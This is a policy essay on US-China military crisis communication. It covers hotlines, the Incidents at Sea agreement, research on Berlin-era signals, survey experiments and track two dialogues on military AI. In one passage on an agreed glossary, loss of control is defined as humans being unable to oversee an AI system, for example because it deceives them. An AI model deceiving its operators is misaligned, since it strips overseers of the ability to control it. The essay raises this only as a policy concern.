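Chinese leaders who would not talk during a crisis have often been willing to negotiate about crisis communication afterward. Freeman and McFarland trace the link between the two countries' leaders to talks that began after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. The 2008 agreement on the defence telephone link followed a year in which China tested an antisatellite weapon and refused to let American warships shelter from a storm in Hong Kong. The two 2014 memoranda came after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties and China walked out of a joint group on cybersecurity. The 2020 working group followed quarrels over COVID-19, expelled journalists and a closed consulate.

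China broke off military contacts with the United States in August 2022. In November 2023, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed to restore them, including telephone calls between the commanders responsible for the western Pacific. In 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was still expecting those calls "in the coming months".

Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values the negotiations as a way to repair relations and places little value on rapid communication in most crises. The second claim has stronger evidence, because Chinese officials turned down calls. The first relies on the timing of agreements, and relations have been bad so often that almost any agreement would have followed a quarrel. American officials had also been asking for the defence telephone link for years before the troubles of 2007, so its timing may reflect their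 persistence as much as a Chinese wish to repair relations.

### Seatbelts for speeders

Chinese officials have long likened American "guardrails" to seatbelts for speeders, because they think a hotline lets the United States send ships and spy planes close to China with less fear of the consequences. Some American analysts accept the logic of this moral hazard objection. War on the Rocks' *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (2020) warns that moral hazard is a particular problem when a mechanism cancels one side's advantage over the other. Near its own coast, China arguably has the advantage of caring more about the outcome and being willing to run greater risks, but this advantage shrinks if accidents become easier to contain.

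American planes were flying intelligence missions off Hainan in 2001, seven years before the two countries had a defence telephone link, so China is unlikely to stop such flights by refusing to answer calls on it. This doesn't show whether later agreements led to more flights or closer ones.

The complaint has a second part, which does not depend on the number of flights. A rule about how an American destroyer should pass a Chinese one implies that the American ship may be there. The two governments disagree about what foreign forces may do in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the 1998 maritime agreement as an American attempt to work on that disagreement while American operations in the zone continued. To Beijing, taking part could look like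 conceding that those operations are allowed. China would concede much less by agreeing to a hotline used only to explain accidents than by agreeing to a code of conduct.

Chinese scholars also argue that the Cold War is a poor model. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military strength, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing puts building up its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and remains highly secretive. A country with a small nuclear force has good reason for secrecy, since its missiles deter an attack only if the enemy cannot find them all.

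That is a good reason to refuse inspections and data exchanges, but not much of a reason to refuse a phone call. American and Soviet launch notices revealed almost nothing about what a missile could do, and a call about a collision need not reveal anything about nuclear forces. If weakness is the real obstacle, China's reluctance should fade as its forces grow.

The broadest Chinese objection is that Washington is not addressing the cause of crises. Chinese officials say stability depends on the political relationship, and that crises come from the American refusal to accept China's political system and its "core interests", Taiwan above all. Foreign Minister Wang Yi set out the official terms in September 2026 in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement that presents the Chinese government's view. He asked each side to respect the other's sovereignty, territory,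 social system and core interests, and not to seek "unilateral absolute advantage". He also said the two militaries should keep up a regular dialogue.

Settling the root causes would certainly do more than any hotline, but the dispute over Taiwan has outlasted every American president since Truman, and aircraft can collide before it is settled. Beijing also has another reason to delay, which Chinese officials are less likely to mention to Americans. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese military writers treat a crisis partly as an opportunity to show resolve and gain bargaining power, provided China keeps "effective control" of it. A leader who thinks he can control an escalation will not be in a hurry to end it by talking. Soviet leaders also tried to gain from crises in 1967 and 1973, but they did so by sending messages.

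Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, is less sceptical. He told the South China Morning Post in 2020 that without proper channels a miscalculation could lead to war, though he blamed American pressure for the danger (*Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*).

### Nobody may speak first

Part of the silence may come from how the Chinese system makes decisions rather than from strategy. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders flow down more easily than information flows up, and few people below the top can decide anything in real time. An officer who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative risks being accused of acting under foreign influence, so it is safer to say nothing until the top leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and the state and settled on a response, which can take days.

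This accounts well for the 12 hours in 2001 and perhaps for Jiang's delay in 1999. It may also help explain the 48-hour rule, which gives the Chinese side time to agree on what its minister will say. It fits the balloon incident less well, because a ministry that publicly explains why it won't take a call has already decided what to do.

The two causes need different remedies. No link design will make a government talk when it has chosen silence as a protest. If officials are only waiting for permission, a better design could give them something they are allowed to do in the meantime.

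Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, for a text link that lets the receiver acknowledge a message without replying to it. Operators at the American and Russian risk centres can do much the same. A Chinese duty officer could then pass the message to superiors without having to improvise a conversation with an American general. Austin could also have sent his account of the balloon in writing, whether or not Wei wanted to speak to him.

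The drone seizure of 2016 shows that an acknowledgement may achieve little. The Chinese crew acknowledged the American messages but kept the drone. An acknowledgement confirms to the sender that somebody is listening, which would be reassuring after a possible missile launch but doesn't help much in a dispute over property.

Freeman and McFarland also suggest relying on contacts too routine to be worth cancelling. In the 1950s, the United States did not recognise China's communist government, and President Eisenhower repeatedly threatened it with nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries still began regular talks, which they quietly continued until Henry Kissinger went to China in 1971. The meetings may have been little more than organised arguments, but historians credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points. Freeman and McFarland propose similar low-profile meetings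 today, along with a non-political coordinator at the National Security Council who would stay in post when presidents change. The coordinator would give Chinese officials a familiar person to call, though they would still need permission to call.

The maritime talks are the nearest modern equivalent, and their record is mixed. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) wrote in December 2021 that the two sides had met regularly since 1998. But these talks then stopped too, and resumed only in April 2024 (Baldor, 2024). They have since settled into two meetings a year, with sessions in Honolulu in November 2025 and May 2026 and in Shanghai in November 2026. Their narrow agenda did not prevent the suspension, but it probably made the talks easier to restart, since the officers could go back to discussing the same rules for the same kinds of encounter.

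### The memorandum of 2026

Relations between the two militaries improved in the second Trump administration. In October 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Malaysia and afterwards announced that they would set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". That December, Alvaro Smith, an American official, told a Chinese general that Washington wanted a wider range of military contacts, according to the Pentagon's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). In the summer of 2026 Smith went to the Chinese embassy for the anniversary of the People's Liberation Army, where he spoke of repairing a "once-broken" channel and said that it should endure whatever happened in the wider relationship (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). In September the Chinese general responsible for the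 Taiwan Strait, Yang Zhibin, met the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, Admiral Samuel Paparo, in Canada, in the first talks between commanders at that level for two years.

Xi paid a state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed the results, including the channel for AI incidents. Below the eight numbered items, it added that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias reported in *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* that the American documents on the summit did not mention this memorandum.

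The Crisis Communications Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon said both sides agreed that practical communication measures help reduce risk, and that they discussed additional channels for communicating quickly in a crisis. China's defence ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later. Its spokesman, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, but he did not mention new channels. By his count, the group, which was set up to improve communication in emergencies, has met four times in six years.

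This time the delay seems to be on the American side. UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？*, a Taiwanese summary of a South China Morning Post report of 15 November, cites three unnamed sources who said that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover. One thought that Beijing wanted to finish it, while the Americans could not agree on how far to take military cooperation with China. The sources may have their own reasons for blaming one side, but the report fits the public record, in which China announced the memorandum and the United States said nothing about it. It also fits the pattern Freeman and McFarland describe, in which Beijing has usually been willing to negotiate in calm periods.

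On 19 November Xi and Trump met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This Chinese account gives no military details, and the United States had not published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported on the meeting. At a summit with Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin the same day, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). That is some evidence that he no longer sees such mechanisms only as a licence for American patrols, though he could endorse them in general and still decline a particular call.

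The memorandum was still unfinished at the beginning of December, and what it covers will matter more than when it is completed. An unnamed Chinese analyst quoted by UDN said that the working group is too junior and that the existing arrangements can handle only tactical incidents, such as a close pass between aircraft. They would be little use in a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan, the South China Sea or Korea. The two governments also remain far apart politically. On 1 December the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that the United States was not seeking regime change in China, which addresses one of Beijing's complaints. But he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports. Keeping that balance involves the alliances and patrols that China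 objects to.

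## What statistics, archives and experiments show

The history of a single crisis can't show what would have happened without the hotline. Researchers have tried to address this problem by counting incidents before and after an agreement, measuring how officials reacted to thousands of messages, and running experiments that change only one detail. There is little of this research considering how old the practice is, and most of it tests something slightly different from a prearranged message in an emergency.

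### Incidents at sea before and after 1972

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement is easier to study by counting than a hotline because it dealt with events that used to happen often. In 1967, American and Soviet warships collided on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The damage was slight, but Griffiths (2010) recounts in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted future guidance to American captains to include the possible use of weapons.

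*Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) gives the usual figures for the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). Serious incidents numbered more than 100 a year in the late 1960s. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, reported only about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983, and credited the agreement with the improvement. That would be a fall of about 60%.

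The two figures may not measure the same thing, since one counts "serious" incidents and the other "potentially dangerous" ones. Definitions make a large difference. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a history of these encounters, lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to a review of the book. The book ends in 2016, so that is about seven a year for all the rivals together, whereas Lehman counted 40 in a year with the Soviets alone.

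Lehman's year also ended shortly before the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983. The Soviet navy then tried to interfere with the American and Japanese recovery operation. An American admiral quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement".

A bigger problem is that nobody seems to have published how often the two fleets met. Suppose they had 1,000 close encounters a year in the late 1960s, so that one in ten led to a serious incident. If encounters had fallen to 400 by 1982, the 40 incidents would still be one in ten, and the agreement might have changed nothing. If encounters had risen to 2,000, the rate would have fallen to one in fifty.

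Other things seem to have changed too. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* reports that the naval historian David Winkler blames the incidents of the 1960s on the growth of the Soviet navy, the Vietnam War and the closeness of the two fleets. The United States had left Vietnam by 1973. Griffiths adds that many Soviet captains in 1967 had little experience of handling ships at close quarters, and they or their successors had presumably learned by 1982. However, the dissertation *Cold War at sea* found that after several benign years, changes in American policy and strategy brought the fleets into greater contact. That would make the low figure for 1982–83 more impressive, although contact may still have been below the level of the late 1960s.

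The agreement also gave both navies a new reason to record incidents, because they could raise them at the yearly review. In April 1980 the United States alleged eight Soviet violations, six of them within eight days, around the time the landing ship USS *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in protest. A legal adviser at the Pentagon replied that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow in May as planned. If the navies did record incidents more carefully after the agreement, the number of incidents fell by more than the figures suggest.

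The reviews' handling of particular complaints is better evidence than the totals. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". When the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures. A general thaw or the end of the Vietnam War would not explain why a particular practice stopped after a complaint about it. Lehman was defending an agreement his service ran, but he was also admitting that American crews had needed to change.

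The agreement could do less about incidents that governments ordered. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. Griffiths points out that the captains could talk to each other during the incident, that admirals discussed it frankly at the annual meeting four months later, and that the two governments settled the underlying legal dispute the following year. He contrasts this with the 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China, which seems not to have helped when their aircraft collided in 2001.

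For forty years, the agreement's reputation rested mostly on remarks and episodes like these. *Confidence-building measures* (Ling, 2012), a Stanford dissertation, was the first quantitative test of whether the agreement reduced dangerous incidents. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) still called it unclear how well current measures would deal with incidents at sea.

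### Why a simple comparison misleads

Another approach is to compare many pairs of rivals and see whether those with agreements fight less. The largest dataset for this purpose comes from Tübingen University in Germany. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, records 303 treaties and organisations among 125 pairs of rival states between 1945 and 2006. It has 5,959 entries, one for each pair in each year.

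The researchers scored each measure from 1 to 5 for how effective they expected it to be. A single exchange of information gets 1, the Incidents at Sea Agreement gets 3 for its regular exchanges, and a shared defence policy, as in NATO, gets 5. They based the scores on the theory that the more burdensome an agreement is for a government, the more it reassures the rival, rather than on whether the measures worked.

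The dataset also counts agreements from the day they are signed and mostly does not record when they end. It would therefore count the American and Russian plan for a joint early warning centre in Moscow from 2000, although the centre never opened. It omits unwritten understandings and unpublished hotline arrangements. The manual does not estimate whether the agreements reduced later disputes, and no published study seems to have isolated the effect of hotlines.

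Governments do not sign agreements at random, and even perfect records would not remove this problem, which also affects simple counts of hotlines. Bernauer and colleagues expected to find more of these measures between rivals than between other states, and Ling found several factors that make them more likely.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 pairs of states are dangerous and 100 are calm. Without an agreement, 40% of the dangerous pairs and 10% of the calm ones will clash within ten years. An agreement halves the risk for either kind, and 80 of the dangerous pairs sign one but only 20 of the calm pairs do. Of the 100 pairs that signed, 17 will clash (16 dangerous and 1 calm). Of the 100 that didn't, 16 will clash (8 of each).

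| Invented case | Clashes per 100 pairs that signed | Clashes per 100 pairs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements halve the risk; mostly dangerous pairs sign | 17 | 16 |
| Agreements do nothing; mostly calm pairs sign | 16 | 34 |

In the first row, agreements that prevent half of all clashes look useless. In the second, 80 calm pairs and 20 dangerous ones sign agreements that have no effect, but a careless researcher would conclude that signing more than halves the risk.

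The remedy is to compare dangerous pairs only with other dangerous pairs, but this requires knowing how dangerous each pair was before it signed. Past fighting is a rough guide at best, because a government that has just had a serious scare may be about to fight or to make peace, and the record up to that day will look the same either way.

Comparing the same two states before and after they sign an agreement has a different weakness. Governments tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, as Washington and Moscow did after the collisions of the 1960s, and better years usually follow anyway. Some of the fall in naval incidents after 1972 could therefore have happened without the agreement.

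### What alarmed the White House over Berlin

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) studies one long confrontation, over Berlin, week by week rather than comparing countries. After the Second World War, Western troops held West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave and threatened to let East Germany control the routes into the city if they stayed. East Germany began closing the border with West Berlin in August 1961, and that October American and Soviet tanks faced each other 100 yards apart. The crisis lasted in some form until 1963.

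The two researchers collected over 18,000 documents. They took Soviet officials' private statements from 3,977 State Department cables, and public statements from 10,715 records of a CIA service that translated Soviet broadcasts and press releases. They used another 3,726 documents from the White House to see how American leaders interpreted these statements. They also searched newspaper reports for hostile acts and found 91, of which 81 were stoppages of military convoys or transports.

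The researchers then divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and read 1,909 of them. In the Soviet statements, they marked any passage containing a threat to use force or cut off West Berlin. In the White House papers, they marked any passage showing concern about Soviet willingness to fight. A statistical model learned which words were associated with the marks and estimated which of the nearly 35,000 other passages would have been marked. This gave weekly counts of private threats, public threats, hostile acts and White House documents showing concern. An average week had about 2.5 of these White House documents.

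The table shows how much one more threat or hostile act raised the number of documents expressing worry when the researchers counted only statements by senior Soviet figures.

| One more in a given week | Immediate rise in worried White House documents | Total rise over time |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 4–6% | 12–15% |
| Private threat | 2–3% | 5–8% |
| Public threat | About 1% | 2–3% |

Deeds had the largest effect, followed by private threats and then public ones. This contradicts the usual theory of crisis signals, which ranks public threats at least as high as deeds, because backing down from them hurts leaders, and puts private threats last. Katagiri and Min think the explanation is noise in the public statements. There were thousands of these, and in a speech Khrushchev had to satisfy Soviet citizens, allies and neutral countries as well as Washington, whereas a private conversation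 with an American diplomat had one audience. Senior officials' public statements did vary more in hostility than their private ones, which fits this explanation.

The effects are small in absolute terms. On average, it took between 12 and 20 private threats from senior officials to produce one extra worried document in the same week. American leaders were busy, and only 13 of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and November 1963 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. Leaders' limited attention is an argument for hotlines that theorists rarely make. A hotline message goes straight to a leader who knows that the other side seldom uses the link, so it should be much less likely than an ordinary cable to be overlooked. An average over thousands of routine statements can't confirm this, however.

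The ranking of private statements above public ones is also less certain than the published abstract suggests. The estimate for public threats by senior officials is so imprecise that its plausible range includes the estimate for private ones. The gap is somewhat clearer when the count includes all Soviet statements, not just those by senior officials. American diplomats cabled home only the private remarks they thought worth reporting, whereas the translation service recorded public statements in bulk. The private remarks in the files may therefore be more alarming on average, regardless of any effect of privacy itself.

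Katagiri and Min also assume that if private threats and White House worries rose in the same week, the threats helped cause the worries. But something else, such as a rumour or an intelligence report, could have caused both. The results largely held when they compared worries with the previous week's threats, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Their example from 1973 is weak. Brezhnev's threat to act alone in Egypt came in the private letter that set off the American alert, but they describe it as a public statement that the Americans misread, and credit private messages with ending the standoff. The episode supports their finding that officials take private threats seriously, but it doesn't show that private messages are better at calming people down.

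Katagiri and Min measured only threats, not reassurances, explanations or claims that something was an accident. This matters for crisis communication because an official who believes a rival's private threat may sensibly disbelieve the same rival's private denial, since the consequences of being wrong are different. They also could not test the most dangerous months, from June to November 1961, because these provided only 22 or 23 weekly observations.

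### Apologies and accidents in surveys

Experiments come closer to testing the relevant kind of message. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different version of a story, and compare their answers. Any systematic gap between the groups must come from the detail that differs between versions.

Apologies seem to help a country's reputation abroad. In two studies, a Russian apology made Americans more favourable to Russia and more willing to support cooperation with it and buy its products, and they showed no sign of thinking Russia weak. The benefit shrank slightly if Ukraine, the injured party, rejected the apology or if Russians objected to it. But the respondents were onlookers whose own country had not been attacked, and they did not have to decide whether to retaliate.

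Kitagawa and Chu, who ran large survey experiments in Japan and the United States for *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion*, note that apologies in practice appear to provoke a domestic backlash. This would help explain why governments so often delay admitting a mistake. It also supports sending the first explanation privately, over a channel that does not require a public apology.

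Other experiments vary whether harm was accidental. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments on civilian deaths in war, two of them with nationally representative samples. Respondents supported using force more when they read that the deaths were accidental than when they read that the deaths were foreseeable. People evidently care about intent, but these respondents had no reason to doubt the researcher's account of what happened. A government whose radar station has just exploded has only its rival's word that the missile went astray, and may not believe it.

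*Appendix to Denying the Obvious* documents three experiments, the first with 954 people, on why secret military actions avoid escalation even when the secrecy is only nominal. A bare denial should not change a careful reader's estimate of who was responsible, but it may provide an excuse for a government that would rather not retaliate. Researchers testing claims of accident should therefore ask people what they would do as well as what they believe.

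All these respondents were members of the public. Public opinion matters to a leader who fears looking weak, but a duty officer and a defence minister will make the first decisions, with more training and much less time. Exercises with officials are closer to that situation, but organisers usually run them for training or discussion and play the scenario once with one group. If the group avoids war after a hotline call, nobody can say what it would have done without the call.

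Researchers have recently begun instructing AI models to play national leaders in simulated crises. They can run the same crisis a thousand times, far more often than officials would agree to play it, with notice given promptly in half the runs and no notice in the other half. But the results describe the model rather than real leaders. The model was trained on many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis and may be reproducing how people write about such events, which could be quite different from how they act in them. It also has nothing at stake, and changing the instructions or using a newer model can alter the outcome. If a model waited longer after one form of notice than after another, that would be a good reason to test both forms on officials, but weak evidence about the officials themselves unless they had already behaved like the model in similar games.

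### Agreement, conflict and a missing test

In both the naval record and the Berlin documents, conduct carried more weight than words. The Berlin documents show that hostile acts alarmed the White House more than threats did. The yearly naval reviews dealt with recorded conduct, and Chai notes that delegates could use photographs, charts and navigation logs to establish who was at fault. This fits the theoretical case for agreeing in advance on evidence that an honest government could produce after an accident.

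Studies using different methods disagree about whether signals work better when they demand more of the sender. Bernauer and colleagues assumed that more demanding agreements reassure more, so they scored a mere exchange of information lowest. Katagiri and Min found that private statements, which are supposed to demand the least, had more influence than public ones in the Berlin case. Both could be right, since a threat that gets attention in a given week differs from a treaty that builds trust over years. But the Berlin result is at least a reason not to rank channels only by how much they demand of the sender.

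Public apologies improved a country's image in surveys, but public statements barely figured in the White House documents. This is probably because the citizens were reacting to an apology and the officials to threats. A government explaining an accident would probably do best to send the details privately and make a short public statement.

None of this research has tested the central claim, that an explanation sent under a prior agreement makes officials wait longer before retaliating than the same explanation sent without one. Researchers could test this with war games in which many small groups of serving or retired officials face the same ambiguous explosion. They would tell half the groups that the two countries had agreed years earlier what each would disclose after an accident, then give every group the same message from the rival. The message would be true in some games and a lie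 in others, so that the researchers could also see whether the agreement made officials too trusting.

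## What unofficial scenario talks have produced

Private experts from rival countries already play through ambiguous crises together, but they don't run these games as experiments. Outsiders hear about the games mostly from participants, who believe in the work and may need funding to continue it. On AI, most of the evidence comes from two series of track two talks between Americans and Chinese. One met in Thailand in May 2024. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run the other, which had held 14 rounds by February 2026.

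### How a session works

Organisers first have to decide whom to invite. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote advice for talks between American and Chinese AI experts, based on practitioners' handbooks, a few earlier meetings and their own judgement. They suggest choosing people with varied opinions of the other country, so that neither team consists only of hawks or only of doves. They also want everyone to know how little influence some participants have. Otherwise a scholar who agrees that a rule makes sense may look dishonest when their institute ignores it.

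Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, attended the Thailand meeting on the American side. He and another former senior official, who remained anonymous, gave interviews beforehand for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Those interviews are the fullest public account of that series of talks.

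Most organisers hold the talks in a country that has reasonably good relations with both sides. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland. Brookings and Tsinghua have held theirs in Bali, Venice, Munich and Dubai. They leave time for dinners and private conversations.

The next step is to agree on confidentiality. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule and think organisers might also keep some names from the public, though not from the governments. Brookings and Tsinghua decided to work quietly at first. Chris Meserole, who helped found their dialogue, remembers that the group published nothing about it for a few years, although two of its leaders described it in a magazine after 15 months.

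Participants also talk to their governments. Before the talks in Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and it arranged to meet them again afterwards. One participant described such debriefings as a beer with old colleagues, and hoped the Chinese participants did the same at home.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designs games for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. In Brookings' webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), she said she writes each accident in the games so that either the United States or China could have caused it. Sometimes the Americans supply the scenarios and sometimes the Chinese do, and she found that their choices showed which dangers worried each side most.

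In the early rounds, the two teams just discussed short hypothetical cases. Later, when they could meet in person, Schneider put Americans and Chinese on the same team, so players had no opposing team to blame. Their scenario was a conventional war in which an AI system makes a mistake.

After playing, participants compare how they read the same event. The group may then draft a list of terms, recommended practices or advice for officials. Schneider said the games had exposed points where the two sides disagreed or misperceived each other, but she gave no examples.

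### The pilot and the algorithm

Shanahan's anonymous colleague described a game that participants had played at an earlier meeting in the Thailand series. A weapon belonging to one of two countries, which the organisers called Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The killing was an accident caused by an algorithm's error, and part of the exercise was to prove this to the other side.

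The players quickly concluded that they could not. Between countries as hostile as the United States and China, the official said, "nobody's going to believe either side". The country that lost the pilot would assume an attack unless the other had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on making its technology transparent. This agrees with the theory of cheap talk, because an attacker would also blame the algorithm.

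According to the same official, the Chinese participants had wanted to discuss broad principles, and the game convinced them that they would have to go into detail. An officer can't work out from a principle such as "humans must remain in control" what to send to the other side an hour after the pilot's death. The official is American, and his account of what the Chinese learned was also a defense of his own side's approach. But the series did go on to produce detailed work, which supports his account.

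Shanahan recalled that the American and Chinese participants misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. Where an American would write "system", the Chinese text might have a word that translates as "platform". In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected to a one-in-four chance of an accident, he asked, possibly as a joke, whether that meant one dead American.

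The game also raised the question of who would investigate an accident, since neither government would let the other examine its weapons afterward. The American team therefore went to Thailand hoping to finish standards for testing military AI, including rules for investigating accidents. They wanted each country to have some reason to trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it.

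The result appears to be a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed that December, after nearly two years of discussion. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the white paper's 22 recommended practices. Most concern testing, such as repeating tests whenever a military moves a system to a new environment. One is for governments to consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents".

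The fuller text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, lists questions those standards might settle, including which incidents require an investigation and whether it may take place outside the country responsible. The standards could also cover investigators' access to classified information, repairs, and how much to disclose. The experts agreed on the questions but left governments to answer them, which would be harder.

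After the pilot's death, test records would be of limited help. They might show that the weapon sometimes misfires, but an attacker could have the same weapon and the same records. Taking every weapon of that type out of service would be more convincing, because a country planning a war would not want to give them up.

The same series probably produced an earlier document, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, a draft from two years of talks among Chinese, American and other experts. Shanahan said that when he joined, around 2020, the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The draft's stated purpose was to find out whether discreet talks could produce agreement on limits before such weapons become too common to restrict.

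### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019. Fu and Allen (2020) write in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the first meeting was in Beijing that October. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has published short reports on the later rounds.

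| Round | Place and date | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beijing, October 2019 | Military systems that use AI |
| 9 | Munich, February 2024 | The first six terms for a glossary |
| 10 | Bali, June 2024 | 23 terms; a crisis simulation |
| 11 | Venice, October 2024 | Risks from advanced AI |
| 12 | Munich, February 2025 | Terminology |
| 13 | Dubai, November 2025 | Grading AI risks; exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently |
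| 14 | Munich, February 2026 | Terms for loss of control; misuse by non-state actors; nuclear and biological security |

More than 30 people took part in Bali, where they discussed in small groups how to manage a crisis involving AI and keep it from escalating (CISS, 2024). The head of geopolitics at Anthropic, an American AI company, spoke there. More than 40 people took part in the fourteenth round (CISS, 2026).

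Meserole thought some of the most useful work came before the first meetings, when the American and Chinese sides each wrote memos on how AI systems fail. If either side believes the other doesn't understand these failures and will skip safeguards, it has a reason to hurry and skip its own. The memos gave each side evidence that the other's experts knew the dangers, but couldn't show whether the other's generals would listen to those experts.

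The glossary took longer. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came out in August 2024, with nine terms added in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese team has a parallel list with its own definitions. The American definitions come mostly from government publications, but neither list is official. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) complained that the two sides still had no agreed glossary and that "meaningful" human control remained open to different interpretations.

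Shared definitions would be better for crisis messages, but knowing how the two sides' definitions differ is useful. The American list defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them. If a Chinese officer used the same term for a drone that had lost its radio link, an American reading the message without the Chinese glossary might prepare for an AI system that was deceiving its operators. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the terms, said the discussions about definitions had continued through periods when substantive talks between the two countries grew more difficult.

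Members of both delegations have also published proposals. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a military AI crisis into four phases: its cause, the action that others see, the harm, and the response. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who leads the American team, replied with a list of measures, several of which match parts of the arrangements that nuclear rivals have made:

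- a shared classification of failures and incidents, which could serve as a list of triggers
- notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled forces such as drone swarms, followed by a report on safety lessons
- standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled weapon has unintended effects
- agreed ways to check that a voice or text message on an official channel is genuine, since AI can imitate both

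Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua added joint crisis simulations and advance notice of deployments. These are individual proposals, not a joint plan signed by the two teams. Kahl also identified a verification problem that missile notices do not have. Radar can detect a missile launch, but it is extremely hard to tell from the outside whether a drone uses AI, so a rival could rarely check whether a government had sent all the notices it owed.

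### Where the nuclear principle came from

The dialogue's best claim to influence concerns the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published that spring, had already listed the same principle among the two teams' shared understandings. Two months after the statement, Kahl told the webinar that the group was proud to see the presidents endorse the principle.

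The order of events is consistent with the unofficial talks having had an influence but doesn't establish it, because the American government wanted such a statement anyway. In June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed that nuclear powers keep "a human in the loop", as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported. That November the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House was interested in raising the matter with Beijing. Another expert told the same reporter that even the craziest dictator could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

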